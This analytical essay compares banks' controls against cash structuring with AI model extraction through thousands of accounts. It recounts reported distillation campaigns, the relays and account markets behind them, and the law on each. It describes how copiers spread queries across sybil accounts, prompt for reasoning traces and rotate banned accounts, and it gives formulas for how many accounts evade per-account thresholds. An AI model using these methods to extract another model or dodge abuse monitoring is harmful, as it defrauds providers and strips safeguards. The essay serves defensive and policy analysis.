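# What banks' controls against structuring can teach about model extraction through many accounts

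## What are structuring and model extraction?

Structuring is splitting a large cash transaction into smaller ones so that none of them triggers a report that the law requires banks to file. Model extraction is copying an AI model's abilities by collecting its answers to many queries. Banks in the United States have dealt with structuring for about half a century, while AI companies are newer to extraction. A campaign is everything one actor does, over however many accounts, and in the large campaigns that AI companies have reported, the copier used thousands of accounts. On its face, this resembles a depositor splitting up cash to avoid a report.

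### Why cash has to pass through a bank

Drug dealers and many other criminals take payment in cash. Large amounts of cash are bulky and attract thieves, and people selling houses usually expect a bank transfer. Much of the money eventually has to enter the financial system. According to the Department of the Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026), the launderer's main objective is then to hide it among the trillions of dollars of legitimate transactions that pass through the United States each year.

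The *Introduction* to the FFIEC's manual for bank examiners describes three steps in money laundering (the FFIEC is the council through which federal bank regulators agree on common standards). Placement gets the cash into the financial system. Layering moves it around, often through many accounts at several banks, to make it hard to trace. Integration brings it back with a respectable explanation, such as the sale of a property. The FFIEC calls placement the most vulnerable step, presumably because somebody carrying notes has to deal with a bank. Launderers can sometimes avoid this by smuggling the cash abroad or mixing it into the takings of a real business. Otherwise, according to the FFIEC's *Appendix G*, a scheme that starts with cash will probably involve some form of structuring.

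Congress targeted placement in 1970 with the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to report certain cash transactions to the Treasury, identify the people who make them and keep records that investigators can use later. Congress has added to the Act several times. In 1986 it made structuring itself a crime and directed banks to set up compliance procedures, and after the attacks of September 2001 it strengthened the rules on identifying customers. These identity checks, which bankers call "know your customer" (KYC), establish who a customer is, who controls the account and what the account is for.

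### Two kinds of report

The best-known product of the Act is the currency transaction report, or CTR. Under *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, a bank must file one for each deposit, withdrawal or other transfer of more than $10,000 in cash. *Notice to Customers*, a leaflet from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, explains that the bank asks for a driver's licence or similar document and a Social Security number, whether or not the person has an account there. The bank files the report whatever the reason for the transaction. A CTR is not an accusation, and the leaflet adds that no general rule forbids handling large amounts of cash.

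Financial institutions filed about 21.5 million CTRs in 2025, or close to 60,000 a day, according to the House Financial Services Committee (2026). The volume is high partly because the threshold has stayed at $10,000 for more than fifty years. If it had kept pace with inflation since 1970, it would now be above $80,000. In July, Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML reporting cutoffs*, quoted FinCEN's director as saying that Treasury officials may take steps to raise the threshold.

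A CTR depends only on whether the cash exceeds $10,000, but a suspicious activity report, or SAR, requires judgement. The eCFR's *§ 1020.320 Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a SAR when a transaction, or several added together, comes to at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the transaction was designed to evade the Act, or that it makes no sense for this customer and has no reasonable explanation the bank can find. The transaction need not involve cash. The bank has 30 days to file after it first detects the facts, or 60 if it still has to identify a suspect. It must also keep the SAR secret from the customer, whereas for a CTR it asks the customer for identification, such as a driver's licence.

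### Forty-five thousand dollars, in five pieces

Suppose a woman has $45,000 in banknotes. If she deposits it all at once, the bank files a CTR. She wants to avoid that, so she divides the money into five sums of $9,000.

If she makes all five deposits at one bank on one day, splitting the money should gain her nothing. The eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires the bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. Deposits at different domestic branches of the bank count together, and deposits made over a weekend count as received on the next business day.

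If she makes one deposit a day from Monday to Friday, no day's total exceeds $10,000, so the bank doesn't have to file a CTR. This is still structuring, because the legal definition covers cash transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, if the person makes them "for the purpose of evading" the report. It is fairly easy to spot because one bank has records of all five deposits under one name, and they total $45,000. If the bank suspects she is trying to evade the report, it must file a SAR.

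But the amounts alone do not establish her purpose, because a restaurant that takes in about $9,000 in cash every day would leave the same record. FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that a series of transactions near $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR. The FFIEC gives examiners the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on a Monday and another $9,900 that Wednesday. It says the bank should not assume structuring but should look into the account's history and whatever else it knows about the customer.

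Now suppose she gives $9,000 to each of five people to deposit in their own accounts, which they can all do on the same afternoon. The aggregation rule still applies in principle, since all five are acting on her behalf, but only if the bank knows that. The bank couldn't tell from any one account, which would show a single deposit of unremarkable size. If the accounts are at five different banks, each bank sees only one of the deposits.

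Structuring through many people or accounts is called smurfing, after the small blue comic-book characters who live in large numbers. The word is usually credited to Gregory Baldwin, a Miami lawyer, in the 1980s. American drug investigators also use it for people who go from shop to shop buying legal amounts of cold medicine for methamphetamine makers. Bankers use the term mule account for an account that is opened by a real person, or in their name, and used by somebody else. Structuring in these ways doesn't require a criminal organisation, or even money from crime. In one example that FinCEN gives bank customers, a married couple sell a vehicle for $15,000 in cash. They deposit $9,500 in their joint account over two visits, and the wife deposits the other $5,500 in her sister's account, from which it is later returned to the couple.

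### How answers become training data

Companies that sell access to their most capable AI models generally keep the models on their own servers. Customers' software reaches the models through an API, an interface that accepts a query over the internet and returns the model's answer. A query and its answer together are called an exchange. To use the API, a customer opens an account, typically with an e-mail address and a payment method, and receives one or more API keys. A key is a long secret string that the customer's software sends with each query so the provider knows which account to charge.

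Providers measure use in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A token of English averages about three-quarters of a word. Providers charge by the token and set usage limits, which cap the number of queries or tokens per minute or day. These limits commonly apply to the account, so a customer gains no capacity by creating ten keys under one account but may gain a good deal by opening ten accounts.

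The answers are useful to a competitor because a language model learns from examples of text, and another model can supply the examples. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The model that answers is the teacher, and the one that learns from the answers is the student. The developer of the student collects prompts that cover the ability he wants, such as several thousand programming problems, and sends each one to the teacher. He throws away the bad answers (code that fails its tests, for instance) and trains the student on the pairs that remain. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, the usual training method adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

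$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token, having seen the prompt and the answer so far. The sum gets smaller as the student finds the teacher's words less surprising. Over enough examples the student picks up some of the teacher's skill as well as its phrasing, and its developer never needs to see the teacher's parameters.

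Much distillation is legitimate. A company may distil its own large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, or license others to train on its model's outputs. But commercial providers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to use outputs to build a competing model. Extraction is distillation that a competitor carries out without permission. The prompts, answers and training may be identical to those in permitted distillation. A provider cannot tell from a single exchange, such as a request to fix a sorting function, whether the customer is extracting the model.

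### One hundred thousand queries, in five hundred pieces

Suppose a competitor wants 100,000 answers from a model within ten days. Using one account, he has to send 10,000 queries a day, or about one every nine seconds around the clock. If the answers average 800 tokens, he ends up with 80 million tokens of training text, or roughly 60 million words. Suppose also that the provider's staff review any account that sends more than 1,000 queries a day, an invented but plausible threshold. This account sends ten times that many. The staff may still decide that it is harmless, since a busy customer-service system could easily send as much, but they can examine all 100,000 queries in one place.

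If the competitor spreads the same work over 500 accounts, each account sends 200 queries, or 20 a day. A programmer working on a stubborn bug could send that many in a morning. Every account stays far below the threshold, and splitting the work doesn't hurt the competitor, because he can combine the answers in one file and the student model learns the same from them whichever account they came through.

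When one actor controls many accounts that look independent, computer scientists call them sybil accounts. The term comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which gave the name to the forging of multiple identities in a computer network. His colleague Brian Zill had suggested it, after a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. Douceur, who worked at Microsoft Research, was thinking of peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. Such a system might protect a file by keeping copies on several machines, but the copies give no protection if they are all on one machine that uses different names.

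The paper's main result is that without a central authority to vouch for identities, attacks of this kind are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Two strangers can prove directly that they are not one person only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass for ten participants. If the tests do not all happen at once, he can pass for any number, because he can reuse the same computer for each test.

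An AI provider is better placed than a peer-to-peer network because it is a central authority that decides who gets an account. But a warning from Douceur seems to apply to it too. Some systems rely on an outside authority without their designers realizing it. For example, a system that tells users apart by their internet addresses can lose its protection if whoever assigns those addresses changes how they do it. A provider that treats a new phone number or payment card as the sign of a new customer relies on phone companies and card issuers in much the same way.

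Banks have dealt with customers who misrepresent themselves for much longer than AI developers have, and three kinds of control they use might carry over. Identity checks, the KYC described above, are meant to establish which real person or company is behind each account. In transaction monitoring, software reviews account activity and raises alerts for people to investigate. Network analysis is the search for payment details, devices, addresses or timing that connect supposedly unrelated accounts.

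Does the competitor with 500 accounts pose the same problem to a model provider as the woman with five helpers poses to a bank? If so, how much would the banks' controls help the provider find him?

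## What do the known extraction campaigns look like, account by account?

Most public knowledge of extraction campaigns comes from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has published the most: a disclosure in February 2026, a letter to senators in June and a long report in September. OpenAI and Google have published less. Three US security agencies also issued an advisory in September. The campaigns differ a great deal. The average account sent about two queries a day in one campaign and about 850 on the busiest day of another.

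### Twenty-four thousand accounts

In February Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. Anthropic gave no start and end dates, so a daily rate can't be calculated.

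The average also combines campaigns of very different sizes. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than a thousand, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

The campaigns targeted coding, software tool use, and agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task step by step with little supervision. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, so that it could use the grades to train its own model, and asked for politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders.

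Anthropic linked the accounts in several ways. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times. Moonshot used several kinds of account, which made them harder to group, but their request metadata (technical details sent with each query) matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax partly by its infrastructure, and the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

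The developers reached Claude largely through proxy services that resell access to it. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether these accounts are among the 24,000. If they are, a single business supplied most of them. Banning the accounts seems to have caused little delay, since Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that others replaced them within hours.

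### Alibaba, counted twice

In a June 10 letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group that develops the Qwen models, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is an average of about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day over the 45 days. The campaign targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

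Three months later, Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributed a far higher total of over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and called this the largest distillation attack the company had ever measured. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, gives this total in the same sentence as a figure of 3,500 accounts. If those accounts produced all of the exchanges, they averaged 43,000 each, or about 470 a day for three months.

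That calculation is wrong because the 3,500 accounts were those active at the campaign's peak, when they sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each. Alibaba used more accounts than that over the three months. One pool alone held nearly 5,000, and after Anthropic banned it, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool, whose size Anthropic doesn't give. Dividing 151 million exchanges by 5,000 accounts and 92 days gives about 330 per account per day. The true average must be lower, since this leaves out the other pool.

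The June and September totals also overlap from May 1 to June 5, so adding them to get 180 million would count some exchanges twice. If the traffic reported in the letter was spread evenly over its 45 days, about 23 million exchanges appear in both totals.

The account numbers are harder to reconcile. Anthropic counted almost 25,000 accounts in the spring, but in September it described a peak of 3,500 and a pool of 5,000 without mentioning the earlier count. Rapid turnover might explain the difference. An account that sent 1,150 queries and lasted only two days would have sent nearly 600 a day. Anthropic may also have changed its mind about which accounts were Alibaba's.

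According to the September report, Alibaba mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps a model works through before it answers. A student model trained on these steps can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning, and Alibaba used the results to help train three versions of Qwen. The identical wording in millions of requests presumably made the accounts easier to connect. The accounts also had disposable e-mail addresses and virtual payment cards in common.

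### Relays, rotation and bought transcripts

The September report covers six other Chinese developers, including Moonshot. Moonshot forwarded some of its Kimi customers' requests to Claude through accounts it controlled, then displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. A service that forwards real users' requests this way is a relay. In one ten-day period, Moonshot's relay sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That averages about 56 requests per account, or about six a day.

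Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. But the requests came from people doing ordinary work who didn't know Claude was involved. One of them, who Anthropic believes is affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance-camera data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally.

The relay carried about 30,000 exchanges a day, a small part of Moonshot's traffic. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to the company between May and July, an average of 250,000 a day. Without an account count for the rest, nobody can say whether six exchanges a day per account was typical.

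DeepSeek ran a relay too, mainly for users who reached its models through other companies' coding tools. Anthropic observed over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days in July, about 80 times the number it had attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic does not say how many accounts were used.

Xiaomi, the phone maker, saved users' conversations with its own models, later replayed them to Claude, and kept Claude's answers as training data. It sent over 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts in 20 days in March and April, or about 13 requests per account per day.

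Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, used far fewer accounts, rotating through 273 in ten days to collect Claude's reasoning. Anthropic counted over 3 million exchanges by Zhipu during those ten days in June, including 770,609 that passed through a program for cleaning up the captured text. It is unclear which of these totals went through the 273 accounts. Each account would have averaged about 1,100 exchanges per day if all 3 million did, or about 280 if only the 770,609 did.

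Counting accounts is the wrong way to measure two of the developers' campaigns, because the people typing the queries were simply using Claude. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges. MiniMax set up a shell company that sells access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the company's purpose is to harvest its customers' exchanges.

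### OpenAI, Google and the security agencies

OpenAI's case involved the least activity per account. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on September 30, dates the first activity to early July and describes the target as "protected reasoning", the record of the model's working that OpenAI withholds from customers. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on July 24 and 25 OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a similar extraction pattern. That is an average of four prompts per user over two days, fewer than many people send to a chatbot in one sitting. By July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

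OpenAI apparently grouped these users by what they asked for. The figure of four includes only the prompts that fitted the pattern, so the same users may have sent many others. OpenAI says it is unclear whether all the activity was related, so this could be several campaigns.

Google reported in February that one campaign had sent over 100,000 prompts to its Gemini model. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. The campaign was tiny compared with Anthropic's totals, since Alibaba at its peak would have sent as many prompts in under an hour.

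The widest accusation comes from the September advisory on distillation by Chinese developers, published jointly by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). CISA is the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok across millions of exchanges since late 2024. The abilities they list include legal work, customer-service dialogue and creative writing, as well as coding and reasoning. The agencies recommend warning signs to watch for and urge companies to share information, but they don't publish the number of accounts involved.

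### Queries per account

The table uses the companies' own counts. The last two columns come from simple division, which assumes that every account was active for the whole period.

| Campaign | Dates | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | up to February 2026 | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 | unknown |
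| Campaign against Gemini | reported February 2026 | over 100,000 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 270 | about 13 |
| Alibaba, June letter | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | about 1,150 | about 26 |
| Alibaba, September report | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | unknown | unknown | unknown |
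| Alibaba at its peak | one day, May to July 2026 | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 850 | about 850 |
| Zhipu | ten days, June 2026 | 770,609 to over 3 million | 273 | 2,800 to 11,000 | 280 to 1,100 |
| Moonshot, relay | ten days, 2026 | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 | about 6 |
| Moonshot, all activity | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | over 12.1 million | unknown | unknown | unknown |
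| Campaign against OpenAI | July 24 and 25, 2026 | 16,000 | 4,000 users | 4 | 2 |

The hypothetical competitor with 500 accounts sent 20 queries a day from each. Xiaomi's accounts and those in Anthropic's June letter also averaged about 20. Moonshot's relay and the users OpenAI caught were well below that, while Zhipu, and Alibaba at its peak, were far above it. A limit of 1,000 queries a day per account might have stopped some of Zhipu's accounts, but the average account in every other campaign with a daily figure would have stayed under it.

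These figures are averages, and no company has published how requests were distributed across accounts. A few accounts may have sent most of the requests while thousands were held in reserve. The daily figures are probably too low for accounts that the provider banned quickly. They also leave out requests that the provider didn't attribute to the campaign, which could be many if an account had other users.

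### How good is the evidence?

Outsiders cannot check most of these numbers. Anthropic says it attributed its February cases with high confidence, based on IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors, but it hasn't published the records. It does seem to have had an unusually good view of some campaigns. According to Anthropic, for example, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. A provider that can read such requests may learn a lot about who is sending them.

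OpenAI has offered much less. It says people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity, but Johnson points out that it cited no technical evidence for this. It told him it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

The agencies say in their advisory that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Moonshot's list oddly includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI allows anyone to download and run. These may be drafting errors, but they are still a reason not to rely on the advisory for exact dates or models.

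The evidence on Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, has a similar gap. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, as saying that the government had information that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. The agencies repeated the accusation in September. But Anthropic's September account of Moonshot mentions only its Opus models, and the one attempt to distill Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. Kratsios may be right, but Anthropic, which is best placed to support his claim, has not done so in print.

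Several accusers name the same firms, which supports the general picture, though less than independent accusations would, because the accusers exchange information. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and the authorities, and OpenAI has briefed an industry group. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with the accused firms, and in February it argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China.

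China's government rejects the accusations. Its commerce ministry first responded after the Kimi K3 dispute, flatly denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to a note accompanying *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. On September 9, a day before Anthropic's report, the ministry called the American announcements groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson also called distillation a neutral technique and said that some American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models. None of these responses addresses the fake accounts, the part of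 the accusation that doesn't depend on one's view of distillation.

The named firms have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to reporters about the June letter or the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but his article includes no reply.

### Where the accounts come from

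The market that supplies the accounts is better documented, because much of it operates in public and independent researchers have studied it. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab describes the supply chain in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026). Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so developers there buy access from relays, which they call transfer stations. Account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk, and other suppliers provide the phone numbers and payment cards for them. The relay operator pools the accounts and sells access to individual programmers, companies and smaller resellers. Few people run the whole chain. When a provider bans one relay's accounts, the merchants and customers remain, and somebody can set up a new relay within hours.

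Qian found that a relay usually charges one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, and puts the discount at 70 to 90 percent. In November, *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (Dekker, 2026) reported an even lower price in Chinese-language Telegram channels, where sellers offered Claude at 6 percent of the official price through mass-produced free accounts for Kiro, an Amazon coding tool. An English-language service called Poison Claude charges 5 to 15 percent of the official price, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access*.

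Resellers can charge so little because they often pay little or nothing for access. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, lists free trials, other companies' unprotected support chatbots and stolen credit cards among their sources. Qian adds unused quotas and subscriptions that several customers share. Some relays also secretly substitute a cheaper model. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 relays and found that models sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical test, while the genuine model scored almost 84 percent.

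A relay's operator sees every prompt and answer, and can also sell records of them. Records of programmers working through real problems with Claude make excellent training data. Several Chinese developers told Qian that the profit comes from selling these logs and that cheap access is a way to attract customers. She could not verify how often operators sell them, or to whom. Dekker found relays that promised buyers access suitable for distillation, or bulk usage data. If Anthropic is right about SenseTime, at least one large developer has bought such records.

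The trade seems to be growing. Dekker found that mentions of Kiro accounts in the channels rose from a few hundred a month in spring 2026 to tens of thousands by midsummer. The security company Okta judges in *Free tokens for sale* that the Chinese-language offers outnumber the English-language ones and operate on a much larger scale.

Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House have misread this market by treating the relays as a tool that a few Chinese laboratories designed for extraction. She says most of the customers are students, professors, programmers and hobbyists who want a better model at a price they can afford. A laboratory that needs a million answers can buy them from the same relay. Anthropic's findings partly fit this, since some of the accounts in Alibaba's replacement pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The number of queries per account may therefore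 reflect how a relay operator divides its traffic more than how carefully any one laboratory was hiding.

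## Is this the structuring problem?

Model extraction through many accounts is only partly a structuring problem. A copier who spreads queries so thinly that no account attracts attention is doing much the same thing as the woman with five helpers. But in the largest campaigns, many of the accounts seem to have served other purposes. A provider that notices the copying too late also cannot recover what it lost.

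### Published limits and secret ones

The woman knows she has to stay under $10,000, because the threshold is in published regulations and is the same at every bank. A copier faces two kinds of threshold. Providers generally publish their usage limits, since customers have to design software around them, but they don't disclose how much activity prompts an investigation, and there may be no fixed amount. Anthropic looks for irregular account metadata and also runs classifiers, programs that sort suspicious requests from ordinary ones. The copier has to guess how much activity is too much, although he learns a little each time he loses an account.

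Exceeding the limit also has different consequences. If the woman deposits $11,000, the bank takes the money and sends FinCEN a form that perhaps nobody will ever read. A copier who exceeds a usage limit gets an error message instead of an answer, or on some plans a larger bill, and he may lose the account if he looks suspicious. She splits her cash to avoid a government record, while he uses many accounts mainly to keep getting answers.

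### Adding up the pieces

The helpers' deposits are of little use to the woman until she collects the money, and the withdrawals or transfers also leave records, so a bank that missed the deposits gets a second chance to notice her. The copier combines his answers on his own computers, where the provider can't see him do it. Losing some accounts also does him less harm. A helper who runs off with $9,000 costs the woman a fifth of her money, but a provider that bans five of the copier's 500 accounts takes away only 1 percent of his capacity, and he can send the remaining queries from the others. Unlike dollars, though, answers don't all add the same amount, since a student model usually learns less from the millionth than from the first.

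A court can order the seizure of money months after somebody deposits it, but a model provider can't take back an answer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models, notes that once a developer has released a model for download, people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and that these copies are far harder to trace than physical equipment. The same would apply to a model trained on extracted answers. The 30 days a bank has to file a SAR would therefore be a long time for a model provider. At its peak rate, Alibaba would have collected about 90 million answers in that time. Late detection still has some value, because the provider can cut off the rest of the campaign. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

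Structuring deprives investigators of a lead but does little harm to the bank, which gains a deposit, so Congress had to compel banks to look for it. A model provider has its own reason to look for copiers, because they may undercut it, although it also earns money from any of their accounts that pay. But copying harms others too. Companies whose API keys have been stolen are billed for some of the copiers' use, and relays have exposed their users' private data. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) adds that a copy may keep the original's abilities without its safeguards. A provider that considered only its own profits would probably spend too little on preventing these harms.

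### How many accounts does a copier need?

Suppose an actor wants *N* exchanges in *w* days and can safely make *T* exchanges per account per day. One account gives him at most *wT* exchanges, so the number of accounts he needs is at least

$$A = \frac{N}{wT}$$

rounded up. For a million exchanges in 30 days he needs 167 accounts if *T* is 200, and 1,667 if *T* is 20.

Cutting the limit tenfold forces him to find ten times as many accounts, but accounts may be a small part of his costs. Suppose, with invented prices, that an account costs $5 and a million answers cost $20,000 in tokens. The lower limit raises his spending on accounts from $835 to $8,335 and his total bill by about 36 percent, which may not be enough to stop him. An honest programmer who sends 200 queries in a morning would use up the new daily allowance in under half an hour.

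Banning accounts quickly works better. If each account survives for *d* days, the actor needs *N*/(*dT*) accounts over the whole campaign. With *T* at 200 and accounts that last two days, he needs 2,500 instead of 167. Honest customers lose no capacity as long as the provider bans the right accounts. The actor could use fewer accounts if he took longer, but the model he is copying may be out of date before he finishes. A launderer can usually wait, because cash keeps its face value.

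The formula can also help test whether an actor was trying to stay under a limit. Moonshot's relay could have kept its 300,000 requests below 200 per account per day with only 150 accounts, but it used 5,380. Either those accounts carried a lot of other traffic, or they lasted only a few hours each, or Moonshot and its suppliers had some other reason for using so many.

### Other reasons for having many accounts

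One reason is that the copier may not be allowed any account at all. Anthropic's ban on China extends to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese laboratory has no threshold to stay under and must go through somebody else even to get ten answers. The banking counterpart is a person under sanctions who uses a mule account because no bank would knowingly serve him.

Another is the free or discounted use that providers often offer new customers and favoured groups. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which it said were the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts. Somebody who opens fifty accounts to get fifty free trials is like a bank customer who keeps opening accounts to collect the sign-up bonus. This may be fraud, but it isn't laundering, and the number of accounts depends on how much the free or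 discounted use is worth.

Even a copier who doesn't care about being noticed could want many accounts for throughput, the number of queries a customer can get answered in a given time. Anthropic thought that DeepSeek's coordinated accounts were "load balancing", or sharing out requests so that no account became a bottleneck. It named greater throughput and reliability as likely purposes, along with avoiding detection. A person who carries four bank cards because each has a daily withdrawal limit is doing something similar, and may not be trying to hide anything.

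Spare accounts also protect against bans. Anthropic says the proxy networks are so broad that they have no single point of failure. Criminals who run mule accounts also keep spares, because a bank may freeze any account without warning. The depositor in a textbook structuring case doesn't need spares, because a CTR doesn't lead the bank to close her account.

Relays, which supply many of the accounts, have a closer counterpart in correspondent banking. A foreign bank that wants to make payments in dollars often holds a correspondent account at an American bank. If it lets other banks send their customers' payments through that account, bankers call the arrangement nested. The American bank knows the foreign bank but may know nothing about the people whose money passes through. Similarly, a provider can correctly identify a relay's operator without knowing whose queries it is answering. Anthropic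 traced one account to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Somebody had used the account to draft a grant application for research on poxviruses, and it exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. This is almost the reverse of smurfing, since many people were using one account.

Funnel accounts are a looser match. People in one region deposit cash in these bank accounts, often in sums below $10,000, for somebody in another region to withdraw soon afterwards. A relay that saves its users' exchanges and sells them to a developer also gathers small contributions from many people for one recipient. But a funnel account's bank can see both the deposits and the withdrawal, whereas the provider sees only the queries, not the sale of the records.

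### What the law says about splitting cash

Under section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the offence is depriving the government of a report, or trying to, so people can commit it even with legally obtained money.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much the depositor has to know. In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. He came back with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino, like a bank, would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. He then went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each.

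Ratzlaf clearly knew about the reports and wanted to avoid them. But the penalty clause at the time applied to anyone "willfully violating" the law, and the Court ruled five to four that prosecutors also had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Justice Ginsburg, who wrote the opinion, observed that people can have harmless reasons for making small deposits. They might fear that a bank's reports would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

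Congress reversed the effect of the ruling later in 1994 by giving structuring its own penalty clause without the word "willfully". Prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant was trying to evade the report, but not knowing that this is a crime is no longer a defence. According to FindLaw, the maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the defendant was breaking another federal law at the same time or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Convictions appear to be rare. TRAC, a research centre that compiles federal court records, had counted four in fiscal year 2026 by about July, though the count may leave out cases in which structuring was a secondary charge.

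### What the law says about splitting queries

No comparable law covers queries. Providers have no duty to report heavy use to the government, so a copier who splits his queries across accounts isn't evading any required report. He usually does break the provider's terms of service, so the provider can close the accounts and sue, though suing requires identifying him, and he may be hiding behind a reseller on another continent.

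The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed their access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who pays for answers and then trains a model on them therefore probably doesn't violate the Act. The provider would have a stronger case against a company that it has expressly shut out and that returns under false names. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against a firm that kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop.

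Trade-secret law has a similar weakness. A provider can hardly call its ordinary answers secret when it sells them to anyone with a payment card, although it has a better argument for the reasoning it withholds. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also permits reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it was made), but not obtaining a secret by misrepresentation. *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), notes that suspects abroad are hard to prosecute and that it is hard to prove that particular answers produced a rival model's abilities. Paying with stolen cards is already a crime, whatever the queries are for.

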